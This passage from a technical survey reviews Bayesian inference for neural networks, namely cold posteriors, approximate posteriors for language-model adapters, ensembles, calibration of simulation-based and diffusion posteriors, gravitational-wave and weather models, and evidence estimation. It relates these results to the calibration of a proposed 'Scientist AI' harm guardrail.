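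Another explanation is that a cold posterior partly corrects a likelihood that overstates the noise in the labels. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) points out that the usual likelihood treats a label as weak evidence. If 100 classes start out equally plausible, observing a training image's label raises the probability of that class for that image to only 2/101, or about 2%. People labelled these images carefully, so the probability should be close to 1. Counting the label 1,000 times would raise the probability to 1,001/1,100, or 91%.

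*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the cold posterior effect appears only when the Bayesian posterior underfits the data, and that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of the claim about tempered posteriors. Researchers still disagree about what causes the effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that it persisted after one team built data augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites work arguing that it depends on the network's architecture. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where *Priors Matter* (2025) found that colder posteriors improved an agent's play in small video games.

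McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, showed that temperature hardly affects predictions once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate. A network with more weights than training examples may be far from that point.

### Approximations that take less computation

*Stochastic-gradient MCMC* is close to ordinary training. It estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and adds random noise to each step, so the weights keep moving among good settings instead of settling on one. It skips HMC's accept-or-reject test, so its samples are somewhat biased. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison, the simplest version, Langevin dynamics, took 10,000 passes over the data, 20 times as many as ordinary training.

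A *variational* posterior stores a mean and a spread for each weight, and training adjusts both. Izmailov and colleagues started theirs from a trained network and used 1.6 times the computation of ordinary training in total. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the distance between a method's predicted probabilities for the ten classes and HMC's, from 0 for identical predictions to 1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

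| Method | Training compute (one network = 1) | Correct, clean images | Correct, corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 1 | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |
| Variational | 1.6 | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Langevin dynamics | 20 | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| HMC, one chain | about 41,000 | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |

The variational method gained three points with 60% more computation. Langevin dynamics gained almost as much as HMC with about 1/2000 of the computation, and it performed better than HMC on corrupted images.

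*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) reduced the extra training computation to almost nothing with an optimizer called IVON. At each step, IVON calculates the loss at a slightly perturbed copy of the weights. It gives a weight a wider spread where the loss is flatter. When training networks such as GPT-2 from scratch, IVON matched or beat Adam, the usual optimizer, and gave better uncertainty estimates. But its posterior is a single bell curve, so it covers only one family of solutions.

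A *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, so it needs no new training. The more sharply the loss rises around those weights, the narrower the bell curve. If moving a weight by 0.1 from its best value lowers the log posterior by 0.5, the standard deviation for that weight is 0.1. The covariance matrix, which records how the weights vary together, is hard to store because it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

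With any of these methods, as with an ensemble, averaging over ten sampled weight settings takes ten runs of the network per query, unless the system uses a mathematical shortcut.

### Language models and their adapters

For large language models, most researchers have kept the main weights fixed and put a posterior over a small set of added weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

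Laplace-LoRA (Yang et al., 2024) fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained adapter. As *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes, the method then treats the model's output as a linear function of those weights, so the Gaussian over weights becomes a Gaussian over the scores for each answer, which the program can sample directly. But even one rank-8 adapter has about 4.3 billion pairs of weights, and a full Gaussian has a covariance for each pair. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Yang et al. needed two further layers of approximation to save memory, and that their method runs a backward pass through the model for each new question.

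Variational adapters avoid the backward pass. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) used IVON and reported better accuracy and calibration than ordinary fine-tuning or Laplace-LoRA, with minimal extra training time. An earlier paper on the same method, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024), found that averaging several sampled adapters instead of using only the mean adapter improved calibration on most datasets but slightly reduced accuracy.

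*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested another Bayesian adapter on larger models and reports negligible extra computation. On competition mathematics, the method improved the calibration of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, more than ordinary fine-tuning, a Laplace adapter and three other methods did. Accuracy also rose, to 51.1%. The method then improved the calibration of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, with no loss of accuracy.

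Published examples of Bayesian inference over language model weights seem to stop at models with around 30 billion weights, nearly all of them held fixed. DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, has 671 billion. Among the studies here that put a posterior over every weight of a language model, the largest model is GPT-2, whose biggest version has 1.5 billion. Stochastic-gradient sampling has been applied to language models in a limited form. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) sampled weights near those of trained models to find which training examples affected a prediction, but most of its text experiments varied only the attention weights.

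These results show that accounting for a little uncertainty in a small part of a model's weights improves calibration and takes little computation. They reveal less about the model's epistemic uncertainty, because every sampled adapter, like the small Bayesian classifier that Chan recalled, relies on a single pretrained network.

### Deep ensembles

Few developers would train an ensemble of frontier models, because M networks take M times the training computation of one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) studies *late branching*, a version that takes less computation because the networks share most of their training and then continue separately on differently ordered data. If five networks share the first 90% of training, the total is 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.4 times the computation of training one.

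The same paper divides a model's avoidable error into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it cannot. Both shrink as models grow, but the detectable part shrinks more slowly, so ensembles can detect a growing share of the remaining avoidable error. With the total number of weights and the data fixed, several smaller models become competitive with one larger model at large scale. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that disagreement between ensemble members can collapse in large models. The two findings are compatible because disagreement can fall in absolute terms while making up more of the remaining error.

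Researchers also disagree about whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. The 2017 paper that introduced them presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson's group counts them as Bayesian, arguing in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that an ensemble's members reach different families of solutions, while a single Gaussian describes only one. Wilson also argued in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) that an accurate Bayesian model average requires only good and varied solutions, not samples from the posterior.

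Hoffmann and Elster (2021) make explicit in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* that an ensemble is a Bayesian approximation if one replaces the posterior with equally weighted spikes at the solutions that training found. Critics argue, for example in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022), that the original method has no proper Bayesian interpretation, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) analyses it in frequentist terms instead.

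The ensemble's weak point is that its equal spikes weight each family of solutions by how often training ends there, which may not match the family's posterior probability. Izmailov and colleagues' measurements support Wilson on average, since the ensemble was about as close to HMC as Langevin dynamics and closer than the variational method. But the ensemble and HMC chose different classes for about one photograph in 12, while separate HMC chains differed on about one in 17.

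### What carries over to Scientist AI

The 2025 Scientist AI design would not need a posterior over weights, because a single network with one set of weights samples causal theories. The network represents uncertainty between two theories by how often it samples each one.

Inference over theories in ordinary language avoids some of the difficulty of sampling weights. A layer with 100 hidden units computes the same function whatever order the units are in, so the weight posterior contains about 10^158 copies of every solution. Theories have far fewer duplicates, though people can phrase the same theory in many ways. Choosing a sensible prior for weights is also hard because, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes, a single weight has no interpretable meaning. A theory can have a prior based on its length. HMC's factor of 120,000 therefore can't be used to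 estimate what a Scientist AI would need.

The findings about accuracy carry over better to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power, because training then comes closer to the single best solution of its objective. In inference over weights, getting closer to the posterior sometimes made predictions worse. A refined version of Langevin dynamics came closer to HMC than the simple version did (a distance of 0.099 against 0.110) but classified fewer corrupted images correctly (76.4% against 78.8%), and HMC did worst of the three. More computation helps only to the extent that the prior and likelihood are right for the cases that matter.

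A prior that favours short theories might avoid the problem with the black pixels, because a theory in which they matter takes more bits to write down. The likelihood is a bigger worry, because a Scientist AI would have to model how often people lie, make mistakes or copy one another, and nobody can specify that as precisely as the label on a photograph. Copied documents would have the same effect as a low temperature, since the system would count the same evidence many times.

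LawZero could check for this by training small versions at several temperatures and comparing their predictions on held-out records. If T = 0.1 predicted best, something would be wrong with the prior or the likelihood, but it would be tempting to use the colder posterior anyway. The probability of a theory of harm could then fall from 5% to almost zero, which would remove the main safety advantage that Bengio and colleagues claim.

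Past results also partly support Greenblatt's argument. On familiar images, methods using 20 times the computation of one network achieved nearly all of HMC's accuracy, and adapters improve the calibration of language models with much less computation. A Scientist AI could use the same methods on itself. Its Predictor would be a single trained network, and another training run would give somewhat different answers. Measuring that part of its computational uncertainty would take about 1.4 times the training computation with five late branches and less with sampled adapters, plus several passes per query. Neither method would reveal a theory that none of the copies produces.

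## Calibration of neural posteriors in the sciences

Physicists, psychologists and epidemiologists already use neural networks to estimate posteriors over the unknowns in their models. They have also developed tests of whether those posteriors are too confident.

Many scientific theories take the form of a simulator, a program that turns a few unknown numbers, called parameters, into artificial data. An epidemic simulator might take an infection rate and a recovery rate and return a map of who is ill after a month. Running it is easy, but calculating the probability of a particular map means summing over every chain of infections that could have produced it. *Simulation-based inference* avoids this sum. A researcher draws parameters from the prior and runs the simulator thousands of times, then trains a neural network to take the data and return a distribution over the parameters that produced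 them. TabPFN learned from simulated tables in the same way, and the same argument shows that a perfectly trained network would return the exact posterior.

This version is called *neural posterior estimation*. In *neural ratio estimation*, a classifier learns to distinguish parameters paired with the data they produced from parameters paired with data produced by other parameters. Multiplying the prior by the classifier's odds that a pair is matched gives the posterior. An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, keeps the parameter draws whose simulated data most resemble the real data.

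The networks save the most time when there are many datasets. In the decision experiments of Wu and colleagues, training a network for four conditions took 28 minutes, and the network then produced posteriors for 100 datasets in 0.2 seconds. MCMC took 39 seconds for each dataset with 500 trials per condition, so the network saves time after about 43 datasets. In 2022 Mischa von Krause and colleagues used this approach to study the mental speed of more than a million people. At 39 seconds each, MCMC would need about 450 days for a million datasets. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, MCMC was slightly more accurate than the network when both fitted the full model.

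### Testing a 90% region

The researcher knows which parameters produced each simulated dataset, so the network is easy to test. Suppose we draw 1,000 new parameter values from the prior, simulate a dataset from each, and have the network compute its 90% region, the smallest region that holds 90% of its posterior probability. The *expected coverage* is the probability that such a region contains the true value. About 900 of the 1,000 regions should contain it, give or take 10.

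Suppose a network's 90% regions contain the true value only 70% of the time. If the exact posterior is a bell curve, this happens when the network's curve has the right centre but only 63% of the right width. A scientist who rejects every value outside the region expects to reject the true value 10% of the time but does so 30% of the time. One repair is to relabel the regions. This network's 99% region contains the true value about 90% of the time, so the scientist can use it as the 90% region.

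*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced a related check, *simulation-based calibration*. For each simulated dataset, the researcher takes 99 draws from the network's posterior and counts how many are smaller than the true value. If the posterior is exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. If it is too narrow, very low and very high counts come up too often. For the network above, the five lowest and five highest counts would come up about 30% of the time instead of 10%. As *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) explains, the check relies on exact posteriors, averaged over simulated datasets, being equal to the prior.

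A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior therefore passes both tests. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) shows that the result depends on which quantity the researcher ranks. We can catch this network by ranking the true parameters among the draws according to how probable each makes the data, because the true parameters usually explain the data better than random draws from the prior.

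The tests also average over the whole prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that even exact Bayesian inference is calibrated only on that average, not for each parameter value. As Hülskamp and colleagues' networks showed, good average calibration can hide errors on particular inputs. In *Posterior SBC* (2025), Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues adapt the check to the data a scientist has observed. They draw parameters from the posterior for the observed data, simulate further data from those parameters, and test the inference on the observed and simulated data together. A guardrail would need a test of this type, since its users care about the particular action it is assessing.

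### Overconfident posteriors

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured the expected coverage of neural posterior estimation, neural ratio estimation, approximate Bayesian computation and several sequential methods, which use early results to decide where to simulate next. The seven benchmarks included models of an epidemic, a queue, predator and prey populations, particle collisions, and streams of stars disturbed by dark matter. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, they trained five networks at each budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations.

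Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but it sometimes persisted even at the largest simulation budget. Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can reinforce early errors. If an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameter values, the method stops simulating them and never gets the data that would correct the estimate.

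Amortized methods tended to be less overconfident than non-amortized ones, and they are much easier to test because one trained network can process thousands of test datasets. Testing an amortized method on the benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized one, even with only 300 datasets per setting for the latter.

Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident. Giving each network its own random resample of the simulations did not always help. Hermans and colleagues suggest this is because each network then trains on fewer distinct simulations. A resample the same size as the original set contains only about 63% of the original simulations.

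Hermans and colleagues argue that posteriors should err on the wide side, since a region that is too narrow can lead scientists to discard a true theory. Under Bengio and colleagues' idea of epistemic caution, overconfidence is likewise worse than underconfidence. Hermans and colleagues' benchmarks covered posteriors over at most three parameters, and they expected overconfidence to be as bad or worse with more.

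*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two remedies for overconfidence. The first, balancing, adds a penalty when training the classifier in neural ratio estimation. The penalty discourages extreme answers by pushing the average probability the classifier gives to "true pair" on true pairs to equal the average probability it gives to "false pair" on false ones. In Delaunoy's experiments, the balanced methods, which include an extension to neural posterior estimation, were mostly either close to calibrated or underconfident. The second remedy puts a posterior over the network's weights, with a prior designed for this task. It reduces overconfidence even with few simulations, so it suits slow simulators. Falkiewicz et al. (2023) take a third approach and add the coverage error itself to the training loss.

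These remedies reduce overconfidence but do not always remove it. Wu and colleagues' networks were well calibrated overall, but combining posteriors from pairs of conditions gave a slightly overconfident estimate of one parameter, the time people spend on things other than deciding.

### When the simulator is wrong

Hermans and colleagues assumed that the simulator describes reality correctly. A coverage test on simulated data relies on the same assumption, so it cannot detect a mistake in the simulator.

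Suppose a scientist measures a quantity ten times with an instrument whose random error has a standard deviation of 1. The instrument also always reads 0.3 too high, but the simulator leaves this out. Even if the network returns the exact posterior for the simulator, its 90% region will contain the true value only 75% of the time. With 100 measurements, the posterior is narrower but still centred in the wrong place, and coverage falls to 9%. On simulated data, coverage is 90% in both cases.

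Neural networks add a second problem, which is that they must extrapolate when real data resemble none of the simulations. Patrick Cannon, Daniel Ward and Sebastian Schmon studied both problems in 2022 and found that a wrong simulator can badly damage neural posteriors. None of the remedies they tried, including ensembles, prevented failure in every case. In 2021, Marvin Schmitt and colleagues had proposed a way to detect such data. They train the network so that its summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard bell curve, and a real dataset whose summary falls far outside that curve is a warning. BayesFlow, the software of Radev and colleagues, includes this kind of check. The check would not catch the biased instrument, because readings that are all 0.3 too high look just like accurate readings of a slightly larger quantity.

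### Gravitational waves

Astronomers have probably tested amortized posteriors on real data more thoroughly than anyone else. When two black holes merge, detectors pick up a signal that depends on 15 parameters, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. Physicists can calculate the likelihood of a signal, but each calculation requires a simulated waveform, and conventional samplers need a great many waveforms.

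*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) uses a network called DINGO to propose parameters, then weights each proposal by its prior times likelihood. The hybrid systems weight a language model's proposals in the same way. Initial draws usually took under a minute. Weighting 100,000 of them usually took less than an hour with a fast waveform model and about ten hours with a more detailed one. A conventional sampler would need several months per event with the more detailed model.

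The *sample efficiency* is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws. Across 42 real mergers, the median was 10.9% with the fast waveform model, so 100,000 draws were equivalent to about 10,900 from the posterior. This efficiency is roughly a hundred times that of conventional samplers. The weighting mattered in some cases. For one merger, the network's raw draws differed visibly from those of a long MCMC run, and weighting reduced the average divergence from 0.0090 nats to 0.0007.

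A low efficiency is also a sign that something is wrong. The efficiency was about 0.001% on detector noise with a glitch and no signal, and about 0.01% on data that the researchers had altered to mislead the network. But a high efficiency does not prove that the answer is right. The weights use the same model of the signal and noise as the simulator, so a network that matched the posterior of the biased instrument above would have an efficiency of 100%.

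Dax and colleagues also say that the training loss guarantees that the network will not miss a separate region of the posterior. The guarantee is weaker in practice, because the loss barely penalises a network for giving an unlikely region a probability close to zero. They tested for such an omission by comparing estimates of the evidence, which a missing region would make too low. For both events they compared, DINGO's estimate was about one standard deviation below that of a conventional sampler. For one of these events, they also fitted a separate network to a million draws from the conventional sampler and reweighted its proposals. The resulting estimate was within 0.01 nats of DINGO's.

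Later systems handle a wider range of analyses. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) describes a version that estimates all 17 parameters of a neutron-star merger in one second, about 1,000 times faster than existing methods, so telescopes can turn towards the merger while it is still visible. In *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025) trained one network to handle missing detectors and different frequency ranges by randomly hiding parts of the simulated data. Their experiments would otherwise have needed 94 separate networks. Training took about 9.5 days on eight graphics processors.

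Su, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, added six parameters that let the signal depart from Einstein's theory. The table shows how the efficiency varied.

| Study | Events | Parameters | Sample efficiency | Time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dax and colleagues, fast waveform model | 42 | 15 | 10.9% (median) | under 1 hour |
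| Dax and colleagues, detailed waveform model | 42 | 15 | 4.4% (median) | about 10 hours |
| Kofler and colleagues | 48 | 15 | 4.2% (median) | under 10 minutes |
| Su and colleagues, first merger ever detected | 1 | 21 | 1.21% | 38 minutes |
| Su and colleagues, a merger with a much clearer signal | 1 | 21 | 0.041% | 4.4 hours |

The studies are not exactly comparable. Kofler and colleagues included a third detector for many events, and their median efficiency with the same two detectors as the 2022 study was 11%. They also note that an error in that study's likelihood probably lowered its efficiencies.

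The efficiency falls as the data become more informative. On simulated signals, Kofler and colleagues' median efficiency was 26.9% with one detector, 6.8% with two and 3.3% with three. More data make the posterior narrower, so the network has to be more precise to match it. For the clearer merger, Su and colleagues needed 2.5 million draws to get the equivalent of 1,037 draws from the posterior.

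Conventional sampling took 177 hours for the first merger and 238 for the clearer one, so the network was about 280 times faster in elapsed time for the first and 54 times faster for the second. Part of the gain comes from running on more processors at once. The weighting stage took 74 hours of processor time for the first merger, compared with 499 for conventional sampling, and 521 for the second, compared with 1,485. These figures exclude graphics processor time and training.

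The speed still made a new kind of test possible. The first merger showed a slight departure from Einstein's theory, so Su and colleagues simulated 1,000 similar signals that obeyed the theory and analysed each one. Noise alone produced a departure at least as large in 11.5% of them, so the observed departure is weak evidence against the theory. Conventional runs would have taken 177 hours each, or about 20 years in sequence.

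### Diffusion models and the guidance term

The unknown is 15 to 21 numbers in the work on black holes, but a whole image in medical scanning or seismic surveys. Diffusion models are good at representing which images are plausible, so researchers have tried combining them, as priors, with a measurement such as an incomplete scan.

At each step from noise to a clean image, a diffusion model follows the gradient of the log probability of the current noisy image x_t. To sample images that also fit a measurement y, the model needs a different gradient, which Bayes' rule splits in two:

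∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The trained model supplies the first term on the right. The second, the *guidance term*, pulls the image towards agreement with the measurement. It is hard to calculate because the measurement depends on the clean image, which is still unknown. The probability p(y | x_t) is therefore an average over every clean image that could have produced the noisy one, and *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) identifies this average as the main computational bottleneck.

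Hyungjin Chung and colleagues proposed a popular shortcut called diffusion posterior sampling. It calculates the probability of the measurement as if the model's estimate of the average clean image were the true image, which ignores the remaining uncertainty about the clean image.

The effect on the spread can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose the unknown is one number whose prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. When the added noise also has a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the clean value given the noisy one is 0.5. The correct guidance divides by the sum of this and the variance of the measurement error, 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54. The shortcut divides by 0.04 alone, so its guidance is 13.5 times too strong. If the sampler takes very small steps down to zero noise, its final draws have a standard deviation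 of 0.14, compared with 0.20 for the true posterior. The sampler's 90% regions then contain the true value 76% of the time.

Developers usually adjust the strength of the pull until the reconstructions look good, which also changes the spread. They can approximate the posterior better by running many particles with sequential Monte Carlo. In 2023 Gabriel Cardoso and colleagues compared several samplers on mixtures of bell curves, where the exact posterior is known. Their particle method came closer to it than guidance methods such as Chung and colleagues'.

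Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that no method can sample from posteriors both quickly and accurately in every case, assuming that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. In their construction, each "image" contains a random string and a one-way function's output for that string. Drawing an image is easy, because a program can pick the string and then compute the output. But if the measurement shows only the output, a posterior sample has to contain a string that produces it, so a fast and accurate sampler could reverse the function.

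Gupta and colleagues also had to ensure that a network of moderate size could learn the unconditional model. They hid the output in the fine spacing of otherwise ordinary random numbers. This spacing blurs away at high noise and is easy to read at low noise. The hardness therefore comes from conditioning on the measurement, not from the prior. The same hardness applies to particle methods, which would need an infeasible number of particles, and to networks trained directly on pairs of measurements and images.

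The obvious exact method is to draw images from the prior and keep those that match the measurements. If each of 20 measurements matches independently with probability 1/10, this takes about 10^20 draws per sample. Gupta and colleagues show that, under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method is much faster in the worst case. Like the general hardness theorems, this result doesn't establish how hard the problem is for real images.

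Methods that use diffusion priors have shown encouraging accuracy on scientific problems. InverseBench, published in 2025 by Hongkai Zheng and colleagues, compared 14 of them with specialist methods on five problems: optical tomography, medical scanning, black-hole imaging, seismic surveying and fluid flow. The diffusion methods generally did well when the training images resembled the true one, but could struggle otherwise. However, the benchmark mostly measured how close a reconstruction came to the truth, which does not show whether the samples spread as widely as they should.

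Evan Scope Crafts and Umberto Villa made a similar criticism in 2025, noting that researchers often test these samplers with priors that have no known formula, so nobody can check the uncertainty estimates. Their benchmark instead uses Gaussian mixture priors, for which a conventional sampler can supply a reliable posterior. On current evidence, guided diffusion often gives a good single reconstruction, but the spread of its samples is not a reliable measure of uncertainty.

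### Training on the conditional question

GenCast, a weather model that Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is also a diffusion model, but it needs no guidance term. Its network takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and a noisy version of the state 12 hours later, and learns to recover the clean version. As with images, its best guess is an average, here over future states consistent with both the noisy version and the recent weather, so the condition is already part of what the network learns. To forecast 15 days ahead, GenCast takes 30 of these 12-hour steps, feeding each result back in as input, and it repeats the whole process to produce many possible futures.

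Price and colleagues trained GenCast on reconstructions of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They compared it with the ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs a physical simulator from 50 slightly different starting points. GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and forecast length, by a measure that rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated uncertainty. A 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on a single Google TPU chip.

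The spread of GenCast's forecasts was also about right. Meteorologists rank the actual weather among the forecasts in an ensemble, as in simulation-based calibration, and GenCast's ranks were close to uniform. The spread roughly matched the typical error of its average forecast. For comparison, the team trained a similar network to make a single best forecast and ran it from many perturbed starting points. That ensemble was overconfident, and the actual weather fell outside its whole range of forecasts too often.

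A guided diffusion model can use one prior with any type of measurement, while GenCast handles only one type of question and would need new training for another. Bengio's Predictor, which takes the context as an input, is closer to GenCast in this respect, but it would have to learn to handle every type of question.

### What the scientific cases have that a world model lacks

All these successes had a large supply of questions with known answers. Simulators produce them by the million for black holes and decision experiments. GenCast had four decades of weather records, so its prediction of each atmospheric state from earlier ones could be checked against the record. A Scientist AI could learn to forecast recorded events in the same way, but its latent statements have no known answers to check against. A coverage test against its own world model would miss any mistake in that model, just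 as simulated data would not reveal the instrument's bias.

The simulation-based cases also involve few parameters. Su and colleagues' lowest efficiency was 0.041%, with 21 parameters, which is what would result if each parameter multiplied the number of draws needed by 1.45. At that rate, 100 parameters would require about 10^16 draws for each effective draw. This extrapolation is crude because signal strength also matters, but Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem gives reason to expect growth of this kind. GenCast produces more than 80 million numbers at each step without reweighting, and meteorologists can check its forecasts against the weather a few days later.

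A guardrail's forecasts are harder to check, because they concern harms that its developers are trying to prevent. To confirm that actions rated at one chance in 1,000 of serious harm cause it that often, to within about 10%, a developer would need about 100,000 such actions with known outcomes, and about 100 of them would have to end in serious harm.

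## Comparing rival theories by marginal likelihood

Coverage tests check a posterior over the unknowns within one theory. A Scientist AI also has to compare theories, which requires each theory's marginal likelihood, or evidence. This is the probability of the data averaged over the theory's possible parameter values. Multiplying the prior odds of two theories by the ratio of their evidence, called the *Bayes factor*, gives their posterior odds.

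### Why flexibility lowers the evidence

Under one theory, a coin is fair, and under another, its bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Any sequence of ten flips has probability 1/1,024 under the fair-coin theory. Under the flexible theory, a sequence with five heads has probability 1/2,772 and one with eight heads has probability 1/495. So five heads favour the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, and eight heads favour the flexible theory by 2.1 to 1. The flexible theory always includes a bias that fits the result at least as well as a fair coin does, but it spreads its probability more evenly across the possible numbers of heads.

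Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write the evidence approximately as a product:

evidence ≈ likelihood at the best parameter values × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

The ratio of widths is the *Occam factor*. With eight heads, the best-fitting bias of 0.8 makes the data 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does, but an Occam factor of about 0.3 reduces this advantage to 2.1. Lotfi and colleagues also give the example of Mercury's orbit. In the early twentieth century, an undiscovered planet or a change to Newton's law could have explained the orbit's irregularities, but either could also have explained many other orbits. General relativity allowed only something close to the observed orbit, so its evidence was much higher.

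### Ten parameters, ten billion draws

Averaging the likelihood over parameter values drawn from the prior gives an unbiased estimate of the marginal likelihood, but the estimate is almost always far too low when the data confine the parameters to a tiny part of the prior. Suppose a theory has ten parameters and the data confine each to a tenth of its prior range. Only one prior draw in ten billion falls in the region the data favor, so a million draws have one chance in 10,000 of including even one from that region.

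To see how other methods do, suppose the likelihood is 1 inside that region and 10^−20 everywhere else. The evidence is then about 10^−10, and its natural log is about −23.

The *harmonic mean* estimator uses draws from the posterior, which MCMC can supply. The average of 1/likelihood over the posterior exactly equals 1/evidence. But all except one in ten billion posterior draws come from inside the region, where 1/likelihood is 1, so in practice the draws miss the enormous values of 1/likelihood outside it, and the estimated evidence is 1. This estimate omits the Occam factor and is ten billion times too high.

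*Annealed importance sampling* starts with draws from the prior and raises the likelihood to a power that grows in small steps from 0 to 1. At each step it multiplies every draw's weight by the ratio of the new powered likelihood to the old one, then moves the draw by MCMC. The average final weight estimates the evidence, usually from below if there are too few steps. *Thermodynamic integration* uses the same series of distributions but records the average log-likelihood at each power. The area under that curve is the log evidence. In the example, the average is −46 for powers below 0.5 and 0 above, so the area is −23, which is the correct value. A run that puts the jump at 0.6 is off by 4.6 nats, or a factor of 100 in the evidence.

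*Nested sampling* keeps a set of points drawn from the prior, say 1,000, and repeatedly replaces the one with the lowest likelihood with a new prior draw that has a higher likelihood. Each replacement shrinks the remaining share of the prior by about 0.1%, so reaching a ten-billionth of the prior takes about 23,000 replacements. The method estimates the marginal likelihood by adding up the likelihoods of the replaced points, each weighted by the share of the prior it represents.

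All three methods need a likelihood that rises gradually towards the region. With the all-or-nothing likelihood in the example, the walks have no slope to follow and would do no better than prior draws. Theories about program code or passwords can have this kind of likelihood.

The *Laplace approximation* takes much less computation. The volume under its bell curve estimates the evidence, so researchers use it to compare neural network designs, as *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions* (2024) notes. However, it counts only one of the 10^158 equivalent peaks that a layer of 100 units creates, so an uncorrected estimate is 364 nats too low. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parameter that affects the data only through its sine. Widening the prior adds equally good peaks and leaves the true evidence roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling.

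### Networks that estimate evidence

The *learned harmonic mean* fixes the old estimator by averaging φ/(prior × likelihood) instead of 1/likelihood, where φ is a distribution trained to lie well inside the posterior. If φ is uniform over the region in the example, every draw gives 10^10, so the evidence is estimated as 10^−10. Polanska and McEwen (2024), in *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the Bayesian evidence with normalizing flows*, used a flow for φ and found agreement with known answers and with nested sampling. φ does not have to match the posterior closely. The method needs only posterior draws and the value of prior × likelihood at each one, so it works with any sampler.

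Cosmologists have tried these methods on the largest problems, usually to compare the standard theory, in which dark energy is constant, with one in which it changes over time:

| Problem (simulated data) | Parameters in the two theories | Method | Time for both theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion of galaxy images | 37 and 39 | Nested sampling, conventional processors | 8 months on 48 cores |
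| Same | 37 and 39 | Nested sampling, graphics processor | 2 days on one |
| Same | 37 and 39 | Learned harmonic mean | 10 hours on one |
| Three future surveys combined | 157 and 159 | Learned harmonic mean | 8 days on 24 |

The last row comes from *The future of cosmological likelihood-based inference* (Piras, Polanska and colleagues, 2024), which projected that nested sampling on 48 processor cores would take 12 years. The two graphics-processor results above it come from *High-Dimensional Bayesian Model Comparison in Cosmology with GPU-accelerated Nested Sampling* (Lovick, Yallup and colleagues, 2025). Both teams replaced the slowest physics calculations with fast neural networks.

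In Lovick and colleagues' comparison, nested sampling and the learned harmonic mean disagreed about the log evidence of the same theory by 1.1 to 2.4 nats, mostly well beyond their stated errors. They still gave similar Bayes factors, because each method's error was about the same for both theories. Using a different method for each theory would have given odds between 3:1 and 41:1 in favour of the standard theory. One known difference is that few of the MCMC walks used for the harmonic mean found a small second peak in the posterior. The harmonic mean's error bars also don't account for errors in the learned φ.

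These problems are small by the standards of machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had successfully used sampling to estimate the marginal likelihood of models with millions of parameters.

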